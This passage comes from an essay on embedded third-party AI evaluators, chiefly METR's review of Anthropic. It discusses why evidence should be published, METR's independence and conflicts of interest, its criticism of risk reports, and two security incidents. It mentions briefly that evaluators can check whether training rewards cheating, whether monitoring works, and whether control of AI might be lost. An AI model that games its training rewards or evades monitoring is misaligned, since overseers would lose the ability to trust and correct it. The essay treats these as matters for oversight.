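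These numbers are illustrative, but the difference is real. Customers are more likely to notice odd behaviour in ordinary use, because they bring languages, jobs and problems that six people would not think to try. Embedded evaluators can see whether training rewards cheating, whether monitoring works, and how fast the lab is progressing.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator therefore has to make difficult judgements, rather than simply check a lab against a standard as an accountant checks a company's books. Outsiders need published evidence to make their own judgements.

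Cotra gives three reasons to publish this information. Other labs can copy safety methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster progress, can argue for a different balance between speed and safety. And everyone can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the labs. She thinks a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack could interpret it about as well as she could. Readers of the acceleration assessment can't, because they lack most of the important evidence.

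METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the acceleration team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

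An evaluator can inform outsiders even when it has no power over the lab. Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's own warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Yet METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In November, the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR's review of the August risk report found that the public version understated the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani report.

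Adding more assessors would bring in different methods and reduce the influence of any one friendly organisation. But each organisation with deep access gives attackers another place where they might steal secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes no one obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

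Review by a few assessors and public release can't substitute for each other. When a lab keeps a model internal, embedded evaluators can recover some of the most important safety information if they are allowed to publish their evidence, but much less of what the public would learn about AI's abilities by using the model directly.

Amodei includes embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation. A law requiring labs to admit them would stop a lab from ending their access after a critical report, and it could let a regulator decide disputes over redactions. Even then, six people working inside a lab would be unlikely to discover how a model behaves with millions of users.
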